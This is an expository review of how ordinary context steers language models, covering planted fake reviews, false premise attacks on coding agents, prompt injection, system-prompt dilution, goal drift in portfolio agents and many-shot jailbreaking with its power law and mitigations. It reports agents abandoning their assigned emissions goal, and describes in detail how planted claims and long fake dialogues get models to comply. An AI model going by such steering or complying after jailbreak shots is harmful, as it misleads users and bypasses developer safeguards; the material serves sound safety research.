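# Steering a language model through ordinary-looking context, without instructions

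## What it means to steer a model without an instruction

Instruction-free steering happens when text in a language model's context changes what the model says or does, even though the text contains no instructions. A travel assistant reads forty hotel reviews, one of which mentions bedbugs, and recommends a different hotel. A chatbot that has answered ten questions in rhyme answers the eleventh in rhyme. Sometimes a person arranges the text to have this effect, but often the effect is unintended. Researchers have studied parts of this phenomenon under names such as belief shift, pigeonholing and premise attack.

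### The basic concepts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Its *context* is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, pasted files and search results. If someone pastes in a mushroom guide and asks "Can I eat this one?", the guide is part of the context. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and in ordinary use these stay fixed. So when the same model behaves differently in two conversations, the difference comes from the context or from chance.

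The context often opens with a *system prompt*, a text in which the company deploying the model sets out its role and limits. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids the model to discuss current weather, probably so that customers don't mistake its remarks for advice about delays. Without a system prompt, a model defaults to the behavior its developer trained into it. The character it shows in that case, which might be courteous, even-tempered and unwilling to swear, is its *default persona*.

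*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behavior in response to patterns in its context. If the context contains three made-up words with their made-up plurals, followed by a fourth word, the model will usually form the fourth plural by the same rule. Its weights do not change, so the rule does not carry over to a new conversation.

Retrieval and agents also bring strangers' writing into the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, as a way for a system to draw on outside sources, such as web results or a company database, while it is answering. For example, when an employee asks about parental leave, the system fetches the relevant page of the staff handbook and adds it to the model's context. An *agent* is a model with tools and permission to use them. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes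 a coding agent that has to add one ready-made software package to a project. It searches a public registry, reads the publishers' own descriptions, and installs one of the packages.

When researchers test whether someone can exploit this, they report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted invented reviews on pages about travel services and asked models for a recommendation. They counted a success when the answer named the attacker's listing as its main or only choice. Reviews that alleged a safety hazard at the competing firms succeeded on 60.4% of queries. That rate should be compared with how often the same answer appears without an attack, which was 0.7%.

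### Steering as a before-and-after difference

A model usually draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can bring different answers on different tries. Its behavior on a question is therefore a distribution over answers, and steering is a difference between two such distributions. Write x for the query, c for the added context and y for the answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as the move

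p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where ∅ stands for an empty context. They apply the same definition to actions, with a, the tool or option the model picks, in place of y. A model can state support for veganism, and it can also book a vegan restaurant; the two measures need not move together.

Suppose you ask a model in 100 fresh conversations whether a town should ban cars from its center, and it says yes 70 times. You then ask it 100 more times, each time after it has read a shopkeeper's memoir, and it says yes 45 times. The memoir has steered the model by 25 percentage points. A single answer could not have shown this, because the model sometimes said no without the memoir. For the same reason, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, first asked their models for a stance on each of 56 controversial claims 50 times with nothing added to the context. They then added the view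 opposite to the majority answer and counted how often the new answers went against that majority.

A raw shift in points has a drawback: a model that already says yes 95% of the time can hardly move further that way. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built an index that makes this limit visible. Take a trait such as agreeableness. Let p₀ be the model's unsteered distribution on it, pₖ the distribution after k steering statements, and p₊ and p₋ the distributions the model would have if every answer pointed toward the trait or away from it. With W for the Wasserstein distance (how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far), the index toward the trait is

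γₖ = [W(p₀, p₊) − W(pₖ, p₊)] / W(p₋, p₊)

If each distribution is simplified to a single point between 0 and 1, a model that moves from 0.6 to 0.8 toward a target of 1 scores (0.4 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.2. From that start, it could never score above 0.4. A low score may therefore mean that the model resists steering or that it had little room left to move. Miehling and colleagues used an instruction, since they put their statements in the system prompt as principles for the model to abide by. The formula also applies to steering without instructions, because it doesn't depend on how the context changes the model's behavior.

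An empty context is the natural baseline for a question of opinion, but a poor one for other tasks. Long text can worsen a model's answers whatever its subject, so a careful experiment also runs a *filler control*, meaningless text of the same length. An agent that has to choose a surf school from a web page needs the page, so Zendel and colleagues kept it and varied the text in the attacker's slots. A friendly review of the attacker's listing, with no complaint about anyone, succeeded only 6.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the hazard claim. This comparison separates the effect of the hazard claim from that of extra praise.

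### Commands, and four things that steer without one

The familiar way to hijack a model is *prompt injection*. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe it as an attacker inserting instructions into the context of a user's agent, for example through a document or web page that the agent opens. A recipe page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI assistants to praise the site.

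OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks the sources of instructions, with OpenAI's own root rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user messages. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, and the model is supposed to treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic sets the same rule for documents and search results. The rule is sensible for commands, but it doesn't protect against false statements, which cause harm because the model treats them as information. Anthropic also asks for skepticism toward unreliable websites, but judging a source is much harder than spotting an order.

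At least four kinds of content can steer without a command.

Examples of behavior can steer a model without an instruction. For instance, a shop owner pastes in eight customer complaints with their replies, and every reply offers a refund. When the model drafts a reply to a ninth complaint, it offers a refund too, though nobody has stated a refund policy.

An assertion of fact can steer a model without instructing it. For example, a traveler asks which of two ferry lines to take on Sunday, and the model picks one after reading a comment that the other has stopped its Sunday sailings. Louck and colleagues call the hostile version a premise attack, in which someone entitled to publish makes a factual claim, with no instruction in it, that changes which option an agent chooses from those it was already allowed to choose. In their registry example, a publisher falsely states in its description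 that development of a rival package has stopped, and the agent installs the publisher's package.

The topic and tone of a conversation can steer a model's reply. A user and a model trade ghost stories for an hour in a hushed, confiding tone, and then the user mentions a scratching noise in the attic. The model dwells on the uncanny, whereas in a fresh conversation it would have suggested squirrels.

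**A model's own earlier outputs can steer it.** For example, a model gets the total wrong when adding up a list of expenses, and the user doesn't notice and asks for a budget. The model bases the budget on the wrong total and repeats that total when asked for it again. Nam and colleagues study this situation and the one in which the user proposes the wrong answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. A filter that screens only incoming documents would miss steering text that the model wrote itself.

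Real text mixes these kinds. The reviews that Zendel and colleagues planted make a factual claim in an aggrieved tone and end by recommending the attacker's listing. A recommendation is close to a command, but this one doesn't instruct the model because it addresses other travelers.

The line between instructions and other context is blurry, because grammar alone doesn't determine what a model should do with a piece of text. People often want something done but give no explicit instruction, as when they paste an error message and expect a fix. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), which compares prompts from 2023 and 2025, found that the share consisting of raw material with no framing instruction rose from 11.3% to 18.3%, while the share making the request through a sentence fragment rose from 12.5% to 21.7%. A useful model has to infer what people want from text that doesn't state it.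 Commands are ambiguous too. Chang and colleagues describe a document with a command to send the completed report to a given address. If the user wants a summary, the command is content to report. If the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate order. If an attacker wrote it and the agent obeys it while summarizing, it is an injection.

### Attack, accident and legitimate learning

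Suppose an agent looking for a clinic reads the forum post "The clinic on Mill Street lost its license in March" and chooses a different clinic. A competitor may have invented the claim, in which case the agent has been attacked. A patient may have confused two clinics and posted in good faith, in which case the agent has been misled by accident. Or the claim may be true, in which case the agent has learned something its user would want it to know. The words of the post are the same in all three cases, and so is the measured difference between p(y | x, ∅) and p(y | x, c). The cases differ in whether the claim is true and why someone posted it, and neither is in the text.

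Context can steer a model even when nobody intends it to. A student may ask for help with a proof that rests on a wrong assumption, or a programmer may miss a bug in the model's code and ask the model to build on that code. Nam and colleagues define their subject around such everyday errors. Geng and colleagues go further and test what they call non-intentional context, in which a model reads or researches a topic and nobody is trying to persuade it. It can be hard to say whether a shift after such reading is an error, since a person who has read a long book on gun control may also reasonably answer differently afterward. The worry is that a model's user may have asked only for a summary and may not know that the reading has changed how the model answers later questions.

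The main purpose of retrieval and agents is to let a model learn legitimately from what it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should take it into account. A defense that blocks everything outsiders write will stop a forged approval, but it will also make the agent ignore a genuine one. The same problem arises in commerce, where a seller's honest description of a product is supposed to influence the buyer.

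Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short proof. They compare a world where the department head approved the refund, so the agent should act, with one where an attacker wrote the same email, so it should not. If the agent cannot check the claim, it receives the same information in both worlds, so any policy it follows must act with the same probability, q, in both. It then carries out the attacker's request with probability q and wrongly blocks the honest one with probability 1 − q. Lowering either error rate raises the other by the same amount, and a more capable model does no better because it still lacks the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

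The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that it does not show that such a pair of worlds always exists. That depends on what the agent can verify, and here the agent could distinguish the two worlds by calling the department head. The proof also does not rule out doing well on average. If forged approvals are rare and refunds are small, believing the email is a good policy that will sometimes fail. But the argument does explain why a detector that examines only the wording is at a disadvantage, and text filters do perform poorly on this kind of steering.

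Two questions matter most for anyone who relies on these systems. The first is whether the model's behavior changes gradually. If it shifts a little with each added example, page or turn, early measurements can give warning of later trouble, and limiting the length of the context gives some protection. If it holds steady and then flips, early measurements may give no warning. Averages can hide these flips, because a hundred conversations that each change abruptly at different moments produce a smooth curve when plotted together. A theory that treats context as evidence, which the model weighs by Bayes' rule, makes specific predictions about the shape of that curve. The second question is whether anyone can detect manipulation that contains no recognizable instruction, and whether the model's internal activity, its behavior over time or the origin of the text might reveal it when the wording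 does not.

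## Theory: why context changes behavior

Researchers have two main explanations for why ordinary text changes what a model does. The first is that the model treats context as evidence of which character is speaking or which task is under way, and continues accordingly. The second, dilution, is that the model spreads a fixed amount of attention over its whole context, so the system prompt's share shrinks as the context grows. Both could be true, but they predict different effects from meaningless filler, which should weaken a system prompt through dilution but provides almost no evidence about a character or task.

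### Context as evidence

During training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers. It predicts the next word better if it can infer from the text whether the writer is, for example, a lawyer or a bored teenager. Later training makes a polite assistant the default character, but the context can still make another character more probable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in *log-odds*. If something has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has log-odds of about 2, and 98% about 4. On the other side, 12% has −2 and 2% has −4. Write c for a concept such as "this speaker is a ruthless schemer", c′ for its opposite and x for the context. Then

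log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any context. The second is the evidence, which is large when a schemer would be much more likely than anyone else to produce this context.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a formula on this equation. They call the probability p(c | x) the model's belief in c, and infer it from the model's answers. Their contexts consist of N examples. Each example is a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the yes or no that a person with a certain trait would give.

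To get the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues first assume that each answer that doesn't fit a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All N answers fit the trait and none fits its opposite, so the evidence for the trait grows in proportion to N. But earlier experiments with many examples had found a power law, in which later examples add less than earlier ones. They therefore let the nth example add A/n^α, where α sets how fast the returns diminish. The total over N examples is about γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1 − α).

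They also changed the models from the inside. In *activation steering*, researchers add a chosen vector to a model's activations while it processes text. Here the vector was the difference between the model's average activations on trait-matching answers and on opposite ones, multiplied by a strength m. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, moving along that direction shifts the log-odds by an amount a·m, whatever the context contains. That is equivalent to changing the prior. With b for the unsteered prior log-odds, the full model is

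log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of a trait-matching answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). It reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero, and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there is no steering (m = 0), the prior is b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The evidence then equals the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples (N) | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior |
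|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The evidence accumulates steadily, and even slows down, but the behavior hardly changes at first, then quickly becomes dominant, then levels off. This abruptness comes from converting log-odds into probability and doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. As a result, sampling a few answers may give no early warning. A tester who samples 20 answers after four examples has about a 70% chance of seeing no sign of the behavior, although the log-odds are already a third of the way to the crossover. A tester who can read the model's probabilities directly would see that the behavior had become seven times as likely.

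A stronger prior delays the change without preventing it. With b = −12, the crossover moves from 36 examples to 144. Steering moves the crossover in the same way. If a is 1, a strength of 2 moves it from 36 examples to 16, and a strength of −2 moves it to 64.

The general form of the evidence term also covers mixed contexts, since answers that fit the opposite concept count against the trait. If 48 of 64 examples show the trait and 16 show its opposite, the evidence is (48 − 16)/√64 = 4 and the probability is 12%, compared with 8 and 88% if all 64 show the trait. Bigelow and colleagues used only consistent examples, so their experiments don't test mixed contexts.

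### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues chose five traits that models rarely show by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of each trait and tested 29 steering strengths. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of a trait-matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula, which has four adjustable numbers, to the 725 averages for each trait.

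To check the formula, they hid the data for a few neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the hidden values. The predictions correlated with the model's behavior at r = 0.98, averaged over the five traits. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97. Two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results, although the crossover correlation for the smaller one was 0.91.

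The test behind these impressive figures is easier than it sounds, because the fitted data always included the full range of example counts at other steering strengths. It therefore shows that the formula can predict how steering shifts an already measured curve, not that it can forecast the effect of 100 examples after seeing 10. Much of the data also lies on a plateau near 100%, which any S-shaped curve would match.

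The main experiments cover only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, yes/no questions about personas, and two competing concepts. In smaller follow-ups, the formula fitted a 70-billion-parameter model equally well, and that model took on the traits after only a few examples. The formula also fitted a task with three possible labels (r = 0.96), though there too only two concepts competed, the normal labeling and a scrambled one. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science. The formula no longer held under very strong steering, which pushed answers toward 50%.

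The formula describes the mean over many sequences of examples, so a particular sequence may change the model's behavior earlier or later than the mean. This is the more serious limit for anyone watching a single conversation. The formula also can't be applied to most steering in ordinary use, because a novel or a friendly chat doesn't consist of countable examples and so gives no value for N.

### Bayesian scaling laws

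Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had earlier derived a related law for the probability a model gives to the next example after it has seen n others. Rewritten in log-odds, its core is

log-odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors of the concept that the examples illustrate and of its rival, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each concept assigns to an example, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. The evidence grows linearly with the number of examples, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.

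Arora and colleagues tested how well several laws forecast learning curves, using small models they trained from scratch on artificial data. They fitted each law to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the remaining 95%. The Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best, a power law. They also fitted the laws to whole curves from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and no law was clearly best. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that a model carries out Bayesian inference, and Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved it.

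Their results bear on safety training. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version its developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the prior of unsafe behaviors, which is like moving b from −6 to −12 in the worked example above, but enough examples still drove the inferred probability of the unsafe concept close to its maximum. This may not hold for every kind of training. In the artificial setting, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also eroded what the model knew about the unwanted behavior, and larger models needed more fine-tuning for this to happen. Enough training might therefore remove a behavior instead of only raising the number of examples needed to elicit it.

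### Dilution of the system prompt

A language model draws on earlier text through *attention*. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns weights to all the tokens so far, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t more would receive P/(P + t) of the attention. A 100-token system prompt would receive half of the attention after 100 further tokens, a tenth after 900 and a hundredth after 9,900. This share falls fastest at the start, whereas in the evidence account the visible change can come late.

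The idea that drift happens because the model pays less attention to its system prompt goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as an order to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At every round, they asked one copy a test question and used a program to score whether it still followed its prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped doing so. In a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt also fell over the conversation.

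Simple dilution doesn't explain two of their findings well. The share of attention going to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas dilution would reduce it steadily with every token. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified geometric model, in which the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in activation space and the other speaker's text does not. The tested chatbot also gradually began to follow the instruction in its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. Dilution could weaken the effect of the model's own system prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model would pick up its partner's instruction. If context works as evidence, the partner's messages could have caused this change because they were examples of the behavior.

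Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also tested a remedy that replaces the system prompt's attention share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. With the remedy, the chatbot followed its instructions more closely but scored lower on a general knowledge test. This result only weakly supports dilution as the cause, because extra attention to an instruction would probably strengthen its effect whatever had caused the drift.

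Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, isolated the effect more carefully in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and measured how far apart the model's internal states were along the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.6), where t is the length of the passage so far, so it fell to about a quarter of its size when the passage was ten times as long.

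Xiang then raised the prompt's attention scores just enough to offset the growing context. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, the exponent in the deeper layers fell from about 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.25, so most of the fading stopped. An equal boost to the opening of the passage slowed the fading much less. This is causal evidence that dilution erases a prompt's internal trace in small models.

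Extra attention to the instruction also changed behavior. With a milder boost, a small chat model instructed to answer only in French wrote 94% of its responses entirely in French, up from 31%. But in a slightly larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the context. These results show that attention to an instruction helps, but not how much of the original failure came from dilution.

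The meaning of the text mattered even in these experiments. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passage, the prompt faded more slowly in the deeper layers of trained networks, but at exactly the same rate in untrained ones. This may be because a coherent passage gives the model more relevant material to attend to, though Xiang did not test that. Some tokens also draw heavy attention while carrying no information specific to the prompt, which casts doubt on attention share as a measure of influence, including in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

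Dilution can affect detectors too. *LongGuard* (2026) tested whether six safety classifiers could spot an unsafe passage surrounded by other text. Adding more surrounding text drew attention away from the unsafe passage. In a version of the test that removed the dilution, the passage received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone did not cause the loss of attention.

If dilution is the problem, repeating the instructions should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Repeating the full persona description cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, while a few sentences about the particular behaviors that had slipped cut it by 87%. The remaining drift doesn't refute dilution, because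 each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply. A repeated description is also new evidence about the character, so both accounts predict some benefit. Still, the shorter text worked better, which suggests that drift doesn't depend only on how much attention the model gives the persona.

### Filler as the deciding test

Some instruction-free steering is not caused by dilution. Geng and colleagues define a belief shift against an empty context, so there need not be a system prompt to dilute. Zendel and colleagues planted hazard claims that worked far better than friendly praise in the same slots, and only the difference in content can explain that. The dispute is about drift away from a system prompt, which either account could explain.

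*Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift in AI agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio under a system prompt telling them to minimize emissions. The agents first pursued profit and then had to return to the emissions goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most agents did at switching back.

The researchers then replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. If distance from the system prompt caused the drift, this filler should have produced about as much drift as the real history. Drift was substantially lower for all four models, except for one model's tendency to leave old stocks unsold, and it grew only slightly with length. This is strong evidence that, in this task, most of the drift came from the history's content, although the comparison is imperfect because the filler was one long message while the real history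 had many turns.

In another version, the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced everything the agent had said and done with strings of random characters. The agents drifted more when the context held more of these replies. Because the replies were meaningless, this suggests that the agents were copying a pattern in what appeared to be their own past behavior. The models most prone to drift in the original task also tended to drift more here, but most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and *Technical Report* treats the result as only suggestive.

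However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that dummy text could also weaken refusals in some models.

The two effects may well add up. Suppose that in the worked example the system prompt supplies 2 of the 6 points of log-odds that hold the behavior back. If a long context removed that contribution, b would rise from −6 to −4, and the crossover would take 16 examples instead of 36. Filler of the same length would remove the same 2 points but add no evidence, so the probability would rise only from 0.2% to 2%. An experimenter can therefore estimate dilution by comparing filler with an empty context, and the effect of content by comparing real text with filler, as *ContextEcho* (2026) does for coding sessions. The filler has to be chosen carefully, because the model can treat nonsense in its own turns as an example to follow.

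## Experiments with many repeated examples

Much of the evidence on steering by example comes from research on *jailbreaks*, which get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and ends it with the question they want answered. Each question-and-answer pair is called a *shot*. The dialogue contains no instruction to ignore the model's training.

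### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried this on five models of the time, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. They had a model without safety training write the harmful answers, put hundreds of question-answer pairs in random order, and sent them as one message. Five pairs had no effect on how Claude 2.0 handled harmful requests, but 256 consistently got it to comply. The same method got it to insult people who had asked ordinary questions. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 pairs were enough to get all five models to give the malign answers.

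Counting harmful answers makes it look as if the first few shots do nothing. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to a harmful answer, which can rise a great deal before any such answer turns up in a sample. Let L be the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over questions. L is 0 when the model is certain to give the harmful answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. With n shots, they found

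L = C·n^(−α) + K

This is a power law, because n is raised to a fixed power. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is the level that L approaches when n is very large. If K is 0, multiplying the number of shots by a given factor always divides L by the same amount. Suppose C is 8 and α is 0.5. Then four times as many shots will halve L:

| Shots (n) | L | Probability of the harmful answer |
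|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

These probabilities are meaningful for a short answer such as "yes", but any particular long answer has a tiny probability, even when the model is very likely to give one like it.

So the underlying change is gradual, with no threshold, as in the evidence formula from the theory section.

L is an imperfect measure of danger, though. Kim and colleagues point out that it tends to fall as the context grows. In their tests of Llama-3.1-8B, L fell steadily as they added harmful examples, yet the model still refused almost every request. A falling L means that a harmful answer is becoming more likely, but it may never become likely enough for the model to give one.

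Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad examples. If so, the jailbreak will be hard to remove without damaging a model's ability to learn from good examples. The larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α on many tasks, so they picked up the bad behavior from fewer examples.

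The model seems to learn something broader than the topic of the examples. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, examples all about discrimination did not get the model to comply. But a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A varied set is better evidence that the assistant will answer anything, because a narrow set could also come from an assistant that fails on only one topic.

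### What mitigations achieved

Anil and colleagues tested whether more safety training would help. They measured how the power law changed during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them. Both raised C but left α about the same. In the example above, doubling C to 16 moves the 37% point from 64 shots to 256, while reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1, with C still at 8, would move it to about a billion, so they wanted a method that lowers α. Training the model specifically to refuse attacks of up to ten shots didn't lower it either. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that fine-tuning of this kind "merely delayed the jailbreak".

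Changing the prompt worked much better in one case. Anil and colleagues put a warning about jailbreaks before and after a 205-shot attack that asked for help with deception, and the success rate fell from 61% to 2%. When they instead put examples of refusals before the attack, the rate fell only to 54%. They left open how much the warning would harm the model's usefulness on legitimate prompts.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed attacks ending in a proper refusal with ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Half of the attacks used made-up markers in place of the special ones that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from user input, so an attacker may have to invent substitutes.

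After 48 examples of an assistant insulting people, the original model gave an appropriate answer 3–4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 97–100% of the time. On the main set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the rate from about 55% to 98%. It also made the downward slope of L, which reflects α, much flatter, and in several tests the slope disappeared. Ackerman and Panickssery think that including the made-up markers in their training data is why they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not.

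The fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. In long, friendly conversations, though, AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

However, Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts within 8,192 tokens, although Kim and colleagues ran the same model at up to 128,000. On the main set of harmful questions, the slope didn't disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots. Their training may also have only delayed the attack for those questions.

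A single refusal can stop most many-shot attacks if it is in the right place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one example of a refused request to each attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Placed at the start of the prompt, the example reduced the success rate only from 63.5% to 58%. In the middle, it reduced the rate to 42.5%, and at the end, after the attacker's question, to 4.2%. The most recent example evidently has far more influence than the others, which probably explains why the refusals that Anil and colleagues placed before the attack did so little. This is also a problem for any theory that simply counts examples for and against a behavior, since one refusal should then hardly matter against dozens of harmful answers.

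Chen and colleagues also studied how the attack changes activations inside two small models. They kept the harmful question fixed, varied the number of examples before it, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt. After one example, the activations resembled those for harmful requests. After 16, they resembled those for harmless requests, and the activations after 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two. This is further evidence that the internal change is gradual.

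They explain the drift by arguing that each example acts like a small step of harmful fine-tuning. But their main equation averages the examples' contributions when it would need to add them. Under that equation, 16 similar examples would move the model no further than one unless the step size also grows, so it doesn't account for the drift they observed.

Newer models resist the attack better. Chen and colleagues report that many-shot prompts succeeded on about 10% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the refusal at the end lowered the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to between 4% and 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 shots. The paper attributes Qwen's 39.5% to 32 shots in one place and 256 in another, so the differences between models are more reliable than the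 exact relationship between shot count and success rate. An attack that escalates gradually over a conversation was more effective against GPT-4o, succeeding 46% of the time on the same benchmark.

Developers' own reports on the models of late 2026 are more general. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, but does slightly worse when someone else has written the opening of its answer or when the system prompt is harmful. Both reports combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show whether newer training lowers α or only raises C.

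### Harmless and meaningless examples

If many-shot jailbreaking works by showing the model bad behavior, harmless examples should not cause a jailbreak. Kim and colleagues tested this with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens in models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests, excluding any that a model had answered when given an ordinary instruction and no examples. They filled the context with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture of both, essays by Paul Graham, or mock Latin placeholder text.

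Harmless and meaningless text often did as well as harmful examples, and sometimes better. These are the shares of the 50 requests that Llama-3.1-70B answered:

| Examples | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 83% | 5% |
| 8 | 4% | 90% | 61% |
| 32 | 2% | 45% | 47% |
| 128 | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 512 | 85% | 33% | 76% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the context matters more than what is in it. Their best evidence comes from filling a 128,000-token context with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama-3.1-70B answered 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests, respectively, so the number of examples made little difference at that length.

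But length explains only part of the results in the table. One harmless example of about 250 tokens raised the rate from 3% to 83%, which can't be an effect of a long context. The rates then fell as the context grew, and rose again only when it was nearly full. That last rise may be due more to models becoming unreliable near their context limit than to length in general.

Other models behaved differently. At full length, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the requests after harmful examples of any size. The content clearly mattered for Qwen2.5-7B, which at full length answered 87% of the requests after harmful examples, 71% after harmless ones and 68% after the essays, but only 10–18% after mock Latin. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only proprietary model that Kim and colleagues tested, repeating a harmless example 512 times lowered the rate from 13% to 3%.

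Repetition had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B. With the medium-length harmful examples, the model never answered more than 10% of the requests when the examples were all different, but it answered 33% on average when given 32 copies of one example. The result depended heavily on which example was repeated.

A more basic problem is that, in all the comparisons above, the instruction at the top of the prompt told the model to play an AI without restrictions. Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, but only with harmful examples. With up to 128 examples, no model given this instruction answered more than 6% of the requests. With 512, Qwen2.5-7B answered 92% and Llama-3.1-70B 78%, while the other four models answered between 0% and 22%.

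Kim and colleagues didn't test harmless or meaningless text under the ordinary instruction, so their results don't show whether such text weakens refusal by itself or only makes the model more likely to obey the malicious instruction above it. A single harmless question with a direct answer could have the second effect by showing the model that questions in this conversation get answered.

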